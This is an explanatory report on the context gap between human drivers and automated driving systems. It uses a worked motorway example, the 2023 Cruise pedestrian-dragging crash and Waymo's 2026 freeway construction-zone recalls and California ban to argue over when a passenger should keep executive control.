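# The context gap between human drivers and automated driving systems, and how handover can bridge it

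## How an automated car decides, and where people remain in control

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for some period, with or without a person ready to take over. It steers, accelerates, brakes and monitors the road, whereas ordinary cruise control and lane keeping leave the monitoring to the driver. Such systems measure the position and motion of nearby objects precisely. Human drivers also use context, meaning other facts about the place, the people and the past that bear on a driving decision. A driver may remember that a crew began digging up the next street this morning, or understand that a police officer's wave means "go round". A context gap exists when a person knows such a fact, the system lacks it, and it would change the system's decision.

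One proposal for dealing with the gap is to let the machine do the routine driving while a person keeps executive control. The person has the authority to decide when the machine drives and what it should do, but doesn't steer it continuously. Judging this proposal requires knowing where a missing fact could enter the machine's decision and who, if anyone, could supply it.

### One decision, from sensor to steering

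For example, a car might be driving itself at 100 km/h in the left lane of a motorway. A truck is doing 60 in the right lane, 110 metres ahead. The car gains about 11 metres on the truck every second and will draw level in ten seconds. It can hold its speed and pass, or slow down in case the truck moves left. Around the next bend, a road crew has closed the right lane and the wind has knocked over the warning sign, so the truck will soon have to move left. A commuter in the car drove past the crew this morning.

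In the classic design, an automated car decides what to do in five stages, starting with sensing. Cameras, usually radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect whatever is in their line of sight. Software turns their signals into a list of objects, each with a type, size, position and speed. It records the truck as a long box moving at 60 km/h, centred in its lane, with no indicator flashing. The sensors cannot detect the closure because the bend hides it.

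Next the system matches the scene against a stored map to work out its own position and to look up lanes, speed limits and junctions. Some companies survey their roads in fine detail beforehand. Others use a coarser navigation map and infer most of the lane layout from the cameras as the car drives. The map is the only stage that can hold facts from beyond the line of sight and from before the trip. It could include a lane closure, but only if a person or another car has reported it and the update has reached this vehicle. Nobody has reported this morning's crew, so the map doesn't show their closure.

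The prediction model uses the tracked objects and lanes to produce several possible paths for each road user over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. Developers train the model on recorded traffic, where a truck that holds a steady speed in an open lane without signalling nearly always stays there. If the model gives a 2 per cent chance that the truck will pull out, that estimate is sound given the information available. The model cannot account for the truck driver's reason for moving left until it affects the truck's motion or lights.

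The planner then generates candidate manoeuvres and scores each one for safety, legality, comfort and progress. A simplified example has two candidates and invented penalties. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1 for lost time. Holding speed carries no penalty if the truck stays put and a penalty of 30 if it pulls out, for hard braking and some risk of a crash. If *p* is the probability that the truck pulls out, holding speed has an expected penalty of 30*p*, so slowing down is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent. If the car puts *p* at 2 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.6 and it keeps its speed. The commuter, who knows one more fact about the road, would put *p* at perhaps 90 per cent, which raises the expected penalty to 27 and makes slowing down the better choice under the same rule. Real planners weigh many more terms and repeat the calculation several times a second,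 so the car would still brake once the truck began to move, but later and harder than the commuter would have.

Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering angle, power and braking, with constant small corrections for wind and slope. The only new information at this stage is about the car itself, so nothing here could reveal that the plan is based on incorrect information about the road.

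Newer systems replace much of the chain with a single neural network that turns camera images, a route and the car's speed directly into a driving path. Tesla moved its city driving to this end-to-end design in 2024 with version 12 of its software. Developers train the network largely by adjusting it until its output resembles what human drivers did in a very large number of recorded clips, so engineers don't have to decide in advance which cues matter. If drivers in the recordings eased off when a truck drifted towards the line or a row of cones came into view, the network can reproduce that caution without a written rule. It can thus learn some human context as habit.

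An end-to-end network is harder to correct than the five-stage car. An operator can mark a lane as closed on the five-stage car's map, and prediction and planning will use the change. An end-to-end network may contain no explicit record of the 2 per cent, and it can take in a reported closure only if its developers have built an input for such reports and trained the network to use it. Neither design can account for a fact that leaves no trace in its inputs, such as the crew behind the bend.

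### Which person is expected to notice a problem

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, from 0 (none) to 5 (driving everywhere, without limits). Nearly all the disputes discussed here involve Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who, if anyone, is expected to notice a problem and act.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and stays responsible throughout. SAE therefore counts Level 2 as driver support and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above. The best-known Level 2 product is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, though its name suggests an automated driving system. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, states in a footnote to the name that the driver must actively supervise and that the product does not make the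 vehicle autonomous.

At Level 3, the driver may look away and do something else but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. The main legal model is the Automated Lane Keeping System of UN Regulation 157. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, summarises its rules. The system may operate only on roads with controlled access and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, such as motorways. Its speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop by themselves.

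At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch for problems. The automated system handles all driving and monitoring within a restricted area or set of conditions, and it must manage its own failures and stop safely without a driver, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver aboard, work at this level.

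People do not always behave as the automation levels prescribe. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors into real Dutch traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden human driver. The assessors were allowed to take their eyes off the road, as at Level 3, yet they generally kept watching the traffic and stayed ready to act, much as Level 2 requires. They were experts on a short trip, with an experimenter beside them asking them to think aloud, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary commuter would behave after a few months of ownership.

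### Where the system may drive, and what the person is aware of

Each of these systems has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. For the lane keeping systems of Regulation 157, this domain excludes road works, tunnels, merges, night-time and poor weather, and the system issues a takeover request when it reaches the edge of the domain. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) point out in *Setting AI in context* that nobody can guarantee any particular level of safety outside the domain.

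Some practitioners confuse the design domain with context. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people, most of them at car makers and suppliers, who used "context" broadly for the whole situation in which a system operates. Two treated the terms as identical. Most described the design domain as a necessarily simplified representation of the context, since listing every relevant circumstance in advance would require understanding the environment completely. All 13 complained that the industry has no standard format for writing down a design domain.

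The car behind the truck is on a motorway, in daylight, in dry weather and at a permitted speed, and every condition the system can check is satisfied. If its design domain excludes road works, the car is about to leave that domain without any signal that it is doing so. Even if the domain includes them, the system has no information about the road works ahead. In either case it will not request a takeover, because it does so only when it detects a reason to.

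Whether the person could help depends on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) applies this definition to Level 3 drivers. The commuter needs to see the truck, connect it with the closed lane, and expect it to pull out. Someone absorbed in a phone may remember the road works but not notice the truck. That person has context without situation awareness, and cannot help in the ten seconds available.

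Avetisyan and colleagues also tried to estimate drivers' awareness. People in a driving simulator played Tetris while the car drove itself, and rated their own awareness every 30 seconds. A statistical model predicted these ratings from 44 participants' eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and personal characteristics, with a correlation of 0.78. A car might one day use such an estimate to judge whether its driver is fit to take over, but the ratings record how aware people felt, which can differ considerably from how much they had noticed.

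A person and an automated car can each hold part of the awareness a decision requires. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of awareness: what the person and car each hold separately, what they share, and what is distributed across the two in different but complementary parts. In the example, the car has the truck's exact speed and distance, and the commuter knows about the lane closure. Together they have enough information for the right decision, provided one can pass its part to the other in time.

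### Three ways for a person to affect the car

The most direct way is to take the wheel. Handover is the transfer of the driving task between machine and person, in either direction. It may follow a takeover request, or the person may start it unasked, which is called a driver-initiated takeover. Only a driver-initiated takeover would help with the truck. The commuter brakes, lets the truck in and hands the driving back to the machine. Because the person acts on the missing fact without entering it into the system, the machine may still lack it on the next trip.

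A person can also instruct the car and leave the driving to it. Drivers already do this in small ways through settings that express their preferences. Tesla lists speed profiles among the features of its 2026 software, along with a choice of whether the car ends its trip in a parking lot, on the street, in a driveway or at the kerb. Telling the car that the right lane is closed around the bend gives it a fact about the road instead of a preference, and this requires an input that can accept the fact and a planner that can use it. If both exist, the person can help without any driving skill while the car still drives with a machine's precision.

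The third way is remote assistance, which SAE defines as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The vehicle continues to drive itself, and the person may be far away and see only what it transmits. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty car belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB, the car sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, and the investigation remains open. The car had stopped correctly before it received the wrong answer, so remote assistance can introduce errors as well as supply missing information.

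### What is on the road in late 2026

In by far the largest group of vehicles with advanced automation, the person in the driver's seat is still responsible for the driving. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in October 2026. That number includes people who bought the software outright, according to *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026). It does not measure how often they switch the system on. More than three quarters of Tesla's new cars in North America now come with a subscription, and the system is available in nine European Union countries, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent News report on the company's third quarter.

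Level 3 systems have done poorly. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both sold them, and Regulation 157 is in force in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties. But Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their offerings, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and a narrow design domain.

There are far fewer driverless taxis than supervised cars, but their number is growing quickly. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Its service had reached 14 cities by early September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are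 Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The same data show that its cars stopped for remote human assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times for every 100 rides, or once every 200 miles or so.

Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's. It had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres in total by the end of September, 苏 reports, while Waymo drove more than 50 million in California in that quarter alone. In July Tesla listed six cities in Texas and Florida where it was expanding unsupervised rides, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver still sits in the car. Since 3 September the Austin service has also used the Cybercab, which Tesla designed without a steering wheel or pedals. A Cybercab passenger who knows about the closed lane cannot take over the driving, and can help only if the car, or someone connected to it remotely, can receive the information.

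## What the context gap is, and the argument for human executive control

In the closed-lane example, the car lacks one fact that the commuter has, but real failures are usually more complicated. An automated car may decide badly because a sensor missed something, because its software produced the wrong result from good data, or because its designers weighed delay against danger differently from the person in the seat. A person might want to step in each time, but knowing the road or the town helps with only some of these failures. A useful definition of the context gap has to distinguish between them.

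### What counts as context

For computer systems, Anind Dey defined context as any information that characterises the situation of an entity, meaning a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. Heyn and colleagues trace how others widened this definition. Systems engineers added the environment in which a system operates, Chen and colleagues added people's activities, roles, beliefs and intentions, and Nemoto and colleagues added time. All of these additions matter on the road. For example, a man standing at a junction with one arm raised is an object with a position, but the context also includes his role as a police officer, his intention to stop the car, and the failure of the traffic lights ten minutes ago.

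Definitions this broad exclude almost nothing. Dey's, for example, includes the car's own measurement of the truck's speed. Kaufman and colleagues define context somewhat more narrowly, separating road conditions, traffic and visibility from outside factors that may affect the passenger's experience without directly affecting the driving. This report uses a still narrower definition, which excludes whatever the sensors are designed to measure.

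Engineers sometimes instead define context by what the machine can use. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) defines it as a "machine-usable state" that conditions a vehicle's learning, risk assessment and control. This suits people building the software, but it would rule out the context gap by definition, because a fact the car cannot accept as input would not count as context.

Missing information creates a context gap only if it would change the car's decision. A commuter knows hundreds of things about a familiar road, such as which petrol station closed last year, but the car needs almost none of them.

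### A test for the gap

A bad decision came from a context gap if the machine would have made a better one had someone told it the missing fact in a form it could use. The case of the truck on the motorway meets this test, because telling the car about the closed lane would have raised *p*, the probability that the truck pulls out, far above the threshold at which the car slows.

Now suppose the cameras have already detected the cones, but the software still puts *p* at 2 per cent. A person looking at the same cones expects the truck to move over. This is an inference gap, because the machine has the same facts as the person but fails to draw the conclusion. Telling it about the cones would not help, since it has already detected them. It would help to tell it that the truck is about to pull out, but that is the person's conclusion. The test has to supply only the fact, because a machine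 that accepted conclusions would pass whatever had gone wrong.

The passenger and the car may also use the same 2 per cent estimate and still reach different decisions because they weigh the outcomes by different values. A nervous passenger might set the penalty for the truck pulling out at 100 instead of 30, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent and makes slowing down the better choice. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists reasons on both sides of a disagreement like this, some for upholding legal standards where local habits are unsafe and others for adapting to how people in the region drive. If a company has built its car to always keep to the speed limit, telling the car that everybody here exceeds it will not make it go faster.

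Sensor limits are harder to separate from the context gap. If fog hides a stationary car from the cameras, the statement "there is a stopped car ahead" would improve the decision, so the case passes the test. The difference is that a better sensor could have detected the stopped car, but no sensor on the vehicle could have detected a lane closure behind a bend. Engineers can fix a sensor limit without involving anyone in the car, although a passenger who notices the obstacle can help in either case.

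In this test, "for the better" excludes false statements that change the decision, like the remote assistant's "No" about the school bus in Austin. Whether a decision is better depends on what people could know at the time. If the truck has a 90 per cent chance of pulling out, slowing down is right even if the truck then stays put. "In a form it can use" makes the test hypothetical, so a car can have a context gap even if it has no input through which anyone could close it. In that case, the person has to take the wheel or put up with the car's decision.

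### The Cruise collision of October 2023

People often cite one crash as proof that driverless cars lack a human grasp of their surroundings. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had crossed against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. It then moved off, dragging her underneath for about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

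The fullest accounts come from Cruise's side. Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned reports with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with officials and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical cause. Smith (2024), commenting on the day's news before any outside analysis, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into a single timeline and advised readers to assume that both show Cruise in the most favourable light. For that reason, the reports are more credible where they admit Cruise's mistakes than where they excuse them.

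Exponent traced the second movement to how the car classified the collision. After an impact, the software checked where it had last tracked nearby objects to work out which part of the car had made contact. The woman was lying so low and so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

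The statement "there is a person under the front of the car" would almost certainly have changed that decision, since the software already had a suitable response and chose the wrong one only because it had the wrong location. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, states that the car would have remained stationary with an update to the collision detection software. The US road safety regulator quoted that statement in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed its investigation. This is a company's claim about its own repair, and Cruise had ceased business by the time the regulator quoted it, but it fits Exponent's account of the software. A correct lane label would probably also have kept the car still.

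Passing the test doesn't make the crash a clear context gap, however. The woman's position was a fact about a nearby object, and the car lacked it partly because of a sensor limit: its lidar could not reach her. Much of the rest was an inference gap, because the car had recorded every fact an alert human driver would have needed to stop and investigate. It had tracked her for about 36 seconds, and one of its cameras had captured the Nissan hitting her. Another camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout the dragging. When a wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion, the software registered a loss of traction. The car eventually stopped because of mismatched wheel speeds, but the software never detected that someone was trapped. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

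The seconds before the crash show an inference gap more clearly. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. Telling the software that a pedestrian was standing in the next lane would not have helped, because it was already tracking her. Exponent thought that reasonable human drivers would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that at least some would have braked or swerved, and that the robotaxi would have had time to stop if it had reacted as soon as she landed in its lane. The mislabelled lane edge was the only failure that involved wrong information about the place, and nobody who could have corrected it knew about it.

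When the car moved off, no one who could contact it knew about the woman either. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited a few seconds, people who knew about the pedestrian could have told it to stay where it was. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision, and thinks that a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. The crash is good evidence for having a person involved, but mainly because the car's software misinterpreted what it had recorded.

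### The argument in five premises

The argument for executive control concerns the cases in which the machine reasons well and still lacks something. It has five premises:

1. Good driving decisions sometimes depend on context.
2. The automated system lacks some of that context.
3. A person who is present has some of what the system lacks.
4. That person can tell when the missing fact would change the system's decision.
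5. Control, or the fact itself, can pass between person and machine in time.

If all five hold, then a person should keep executive control while the machine does the routine driving. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that someone can keep control at one level while losing it at another. For example, a delivery company sets its drivers' routes but leaves the steering to them. A passenger with executive control has a role like the company's. The passenger picks the destination, rules out a street or tells the car to hold back, and the machine handles the continual sensing, deciding and steering. The definition also includes resetting goals, so a passenger who can choose a destination at the start but can't revise anything on the way has very little control.

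Drivers draw on their memory of the thousand earlier times they made the same left turn, as Axios' *A car that's better without a driver* describes, and they interpret other drivers' gestures. Such context is worth using whenever somebody has it. If somebody knows that a lane is closed, for example, even a very safe car would be safer if it slowed down. This is true even though context may matter too little on the average trip to be worth much, and a machine that never tires or looks away could crash less often than people do while ignoring local knowledge entirely.

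*Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) illustrates the second premise with an unusual road sign that is new to the software but that a human can interpret from its surroundings. But this deficit is shrinking. Cars can receive reports of closures, and *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025) describes systems that reason about social situations and infer what people want. The premise holds as long as there are some relevant facts that the machine cannot access on some trips, such as the presence of an unreported road crew. However, the fewer such facts there are, the less useful a standby human is, and at some point the benefit no longer justifies the effort of paying attention.

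Whether the person has the missing fact depends on who is in the car. A commuter on a daily route often has it. A tourist in a robotaxi from the airport probably knows less about the streets than the map shows, and may contribute only a better view of what is happening on the pavement.

The fourth premise is the most demanding, and people tend to skip over it. The commuter has to know that the lane is closed, that the car lacks this information, and that the car would act differently with it. Most cars give their passengers no way to check the last two. A person who guesses wrong will override good decisions, so the argument needs evidence about how well people recognise a broken-leg case, in which they know a rare, decisive fact that a generally accurate formula leaves out. Drivers do form opinions about their cars' limits. Those interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) were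 comfortable using autopilot on monotonous motorway commutes, while one would not trust it along a boardwalk on a crowded tourist day. These opinions may not match how the system performs.

Inattention threatens the last premise. John Havens, who directed an ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, told the Future of Life Institute that the most dangerous arrangement is to tell people to sit there because the system works 99 per cent of the time. They stop paying attention and then struggle to refocus when something goes wrong. A driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* said that on the motorway "you can sing and dance and eat dinner in there", provided you hold the wheel and watch the road. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews six such pitfalls of automation as part of a debate over whether people and machines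 should take turns at a task or do it together.

The objection applies more strongly to taking the wheel than to passing on a fact. A driver who has been eating dinner may need many seconds to regain a sense of the traffic. But context often concerns the place or the past, so a person can supply it well before it matters. The commuter could mention the closed lane before leaving the house and then sleep during the drive.

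Even so, the last three premises must all hold for the same person on the same occasion. As an invented example, if the person in the car has the missing fact half the times it matters, recognises its importance in half of those cases and acts in time in half of the rest, executive control will work in one case in eight. That could still be worthwhile if stepping in takes little effort and people rarely do it by mistake.

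### What the machine has and the person lacks

An automated car also has information that the driver lacks, because it senses in every direction at once while a person looks one way at a time. Suppose the commuter remembers the road works and brakes hard, with a motorcycle five metres behind. The car's rear sensors have measured the motorcycle's distance and speed, but the commuter hasn't checked the mirror. The commuter is right to slow down, but couldn't have known from the fact about the lane that braking hard was wrong.

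A fleet can also have records that no single driver could match. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, imagine a traveller's first trip from the San Francisco Bay Area to a campground in Yosemite. The car could draw on a thousand similar trips by other people, so the traveller would need to step in only where their requirements differ from the majority's. Drivers' knowledge is rarely pooled this way. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* describes drivers' judgements about where autopilot works as individual, with no collective record that could help improve the system.

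Those records may show that the person's information is out of date. The road crew might have left at noon, and a dozen cars from the same fleet might have used the reopened lane since. The test then also applies in reverse, by asking whether the commuter would still want the car to slow down if they knew what it has on record. When there is time, this is a good reason to tell the car about the closure instead of grabbing the wheel. The car can combine a message such as "the right lane was closed at eight this morning" with newer reports and what it detects of the motorcycle behind, while a driver who takes over acts on only part of that information.

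### Who has argued for it

Parts of this argument appear in several fields, often with different conclusions. Schmidt and Herrmann make nearly the whole argument. They propose that machines make most decisions and users intervene in exceptional cases, which can compensate for a system's limited awareness of its situation. They don't expect users to monitor the machine continuously, because people are bad at it. Havens treats human involvement as the default until there is evidence that leaving people out is beneficial more often than not. This puts the burden of proof on the automation, so nobody has to identify a particular fact the system lacks to justify keeping people involved. In the separate debate about meaningful human control, concerns about responsibility lead to a similar position.

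*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, draws a less hopeful conclusion from the second premise. It argues that machines are difficult to team with humans because they cannot read the context of use. This is a problem for executive control, because when a car has no sign that a fact is missing, the person has to notice without its help.

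Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who advised the US road safety regulator, made a more sweeping claim in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that the AI in cars cannot understand the situation, the context or "any unobserved factors that a person would consider". She proposes testing, limits on where the systems may operate, and stronger regulation, but not executive control for passengers. Some of her evidence concerns inference more than context. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus even though it had the correct lidar data it needed, because its software rejected those data and estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Her claim is also too broad for systems that can use a reported lane closure, or that have learned from human drivers to slow down near a row of cones.

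### Knowledge that drivers cannot state

Some of what drivers know is what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who worked on automated driving at Nissan, told Axios that people drive differently on a university campus, on the main shopping street nearby and in a beach town half an hour away, and that they do it without thinking. A related argument about the limits of automation is that if drivers can't state what they know, engineers can't write it into a machine, so people should keep the decisions that depend on it. This argument would keep some decisions from the machine altogether, whereas the five premises allow it to make almost any decision until a person has a reason to step in.

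The argument that if people can't state what they know, it can't be written into a machine was more convincing when engineers programmed driving behaviour by hand. A network that learns from recordings can pick up how people drive in beach towns without anyone describing it, as long as the knowledge regularly shows in what drivers do, such as slowing down near crowded pavements. But a resident's unease about one corner, after a near miss there last winter, may leave too faint a trace in the recordings for any network to learn.

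The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised an objection to delegation that better training would not remove. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* explains that he distinguished reckoning, which is skill in calculation, from judgment, which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He thought that deep learning would not produce genuine intelligence, however well it calculated. Even if he was right, most driving decisions, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front, need only reckoning. Deciding whether to mount a crowded pavement to let an ambulance through may call for judgment. Executive control roughly leaves reckoning to the car and judgment to the passenger, but the passenger may not be paying enough attention to use that authority.

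Tacit knowledge also limits what a person can do by talking to the car. The resident who feels uneasy about the corner but can't say why has no fact to pass on. She can ask the car to slow down, which it may be able to do without a reason, or she can take the wheel.

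## Knowledge of the place: road works and past experience

Most local knowledge consists of simple facts, such as that a ramp is shut tonight or that a dip in the road floods after heavy rain. Road works regularly create new facts of this kind. In 2026, they twice forced Waymo to take its robotaxis off freeways (motorways).

### Why road works are hard

When a crew moves the lanes, a car's stored map becomes wrong at that spot. For example, the map and the old paint both show three lanes, but a row of cones leaves only two. Human drivers usually follow the most temporary marking. Engineers can write that rule into software, but the software must still identify which objects count as markings, because a stray cone left in the gutter after last week's job doesn't mark anything.

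Cones also close a lane only by convention. The US federal manual on signs and markings advises crews to space them along a closed lane no further apart, in feet, than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph, that allows gaps of 130 feet, or about 40 metres. The limit is half as much on the diagonal row that moves traffic out of the lane, which at that speed limit has about a dozen cones over 240 metres. A car at the speed limit covers that distance in eight seconds. Software that treats each cone as a separate small obstacle will detect plenty of space to drive between them, so it has to group the cones into a line and treat the whole line as impassable.

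The layout of road works can change within a single night, so a map that was right at midnight may be wrong at three. A crew can close a lane at ten in the evening, move the closure two kilometres down the road by two in the morning and clear everything away before the rush hour. Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, also notes how quickly lanes, cones and signs change.

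The meaning of a scene at road works can depend on what the workers are trying to do. A gap in a line of cones might be there because a lorry knocked one over, or because the crew left an entrance for its own lorries. If a crew lorry turns through the gap, following it is a mistake for any driver who isn't part of the crew. Drivers work this out from a rough idea of how road crews operate, though few could list the rules they use.

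Level 3 lane keeping systems can leave road works to the driver. A company selling driverless trips along a whole freeway can't.

### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first incidents in its recall filings date from the following April. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo reported that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them.

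On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade was a passenger in a robotaxi that did the same on Highway 101 that month. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he says the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. He remembers signs and lights as well as cones. A highway patrol car chased the robotaxi, with shouts of "Stop Waymo", until it left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential area.

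The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, pulling its taxis off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). On 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of its fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the whole fleet and the recall consisted of new software and operating procedures, so nobody had to bring a car in.

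In the first version of its recall report, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised improvements in general terms. The amended version of 2 July gave details. The new software was better at recognising freeway works, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside a work zone. Waymo had also changed its operations to identify planned works earlier and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered a work zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. In a July statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said the return included areas with construction. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public rides restarted in late July.

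The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of these incidents.

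California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. It called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that the incursions had continued despite the corrections made after May. It also cited a car that had tried to pass police slowing the traffic on Interstate 280. The order covers driverless testing as well as rides. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* that the order will stand until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

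The order became public on 17 November. The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed a further recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles of both its current generations, and another over officers directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. At the end of the month Rivers described keeping the cars off freeways as the only remedy so far.

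The spring and autumn figures add up to 24 incidents. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because the spring recall reports omit the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and roughly 900 people a year die in US work zone crashes. But the DMV had a good reason to act without a rate, because Waymo's cars made much the same mistake after the company had identified causes, installed a remedy across the fleet and returned to the freeways.

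### Which gap each incident shows

One way to sort these incidents is to ask whether an alert driver who had never driven the road would have done the right thing from the scene alone. If so, the car's main problem was not a lack of local knowledge.

The six Phoenix incidents come closest to a context gap. The road works were planned, so somebody knew about the closures before any car arrived. A car whose map showed that the ramp was closed that night would almost certainly have taken another route. Waymo's remedy included finding planned works earlier, which suggests that the cars lacked this information, although the recall report doesn't describe what their maps contained. The missing map entry was a context gap, but a stranger to the area could still have read the closure signs. The cars' failure to recognise them was a separate fault in perception or inference.

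In the Bay Area in May, an alert driver new to the area would have stayed out of the coned lanes. Waymo gives two possible causes without saying which applied to which car. One is that the system failed to recognise the road works, which is an inference gap if its sensors had registered the cones. The other is that it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a different kind of fault. For example, if a planner assigns a penalty of 30 to squeezing in front of a fast car in the next lane and 10 to crossing a line of cones, it will cross the cones. Adding the information that the lane is closed won't change that if the penalty of 10 already reflects the closure. Slade's account of a car that tried to merge before it went through the cones fits this second explanation, though one passenger's memory can't confirm it.

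An earlier warning could have helped even there. A car warned of a closed lane two kilometres ahead can change lanes in a quiet moment and may never have to choose between the cones and a fast car. Information about the place can make up for poor inference or bad weights, so a successful warning doesn't prove that missing context caused the original mistake.

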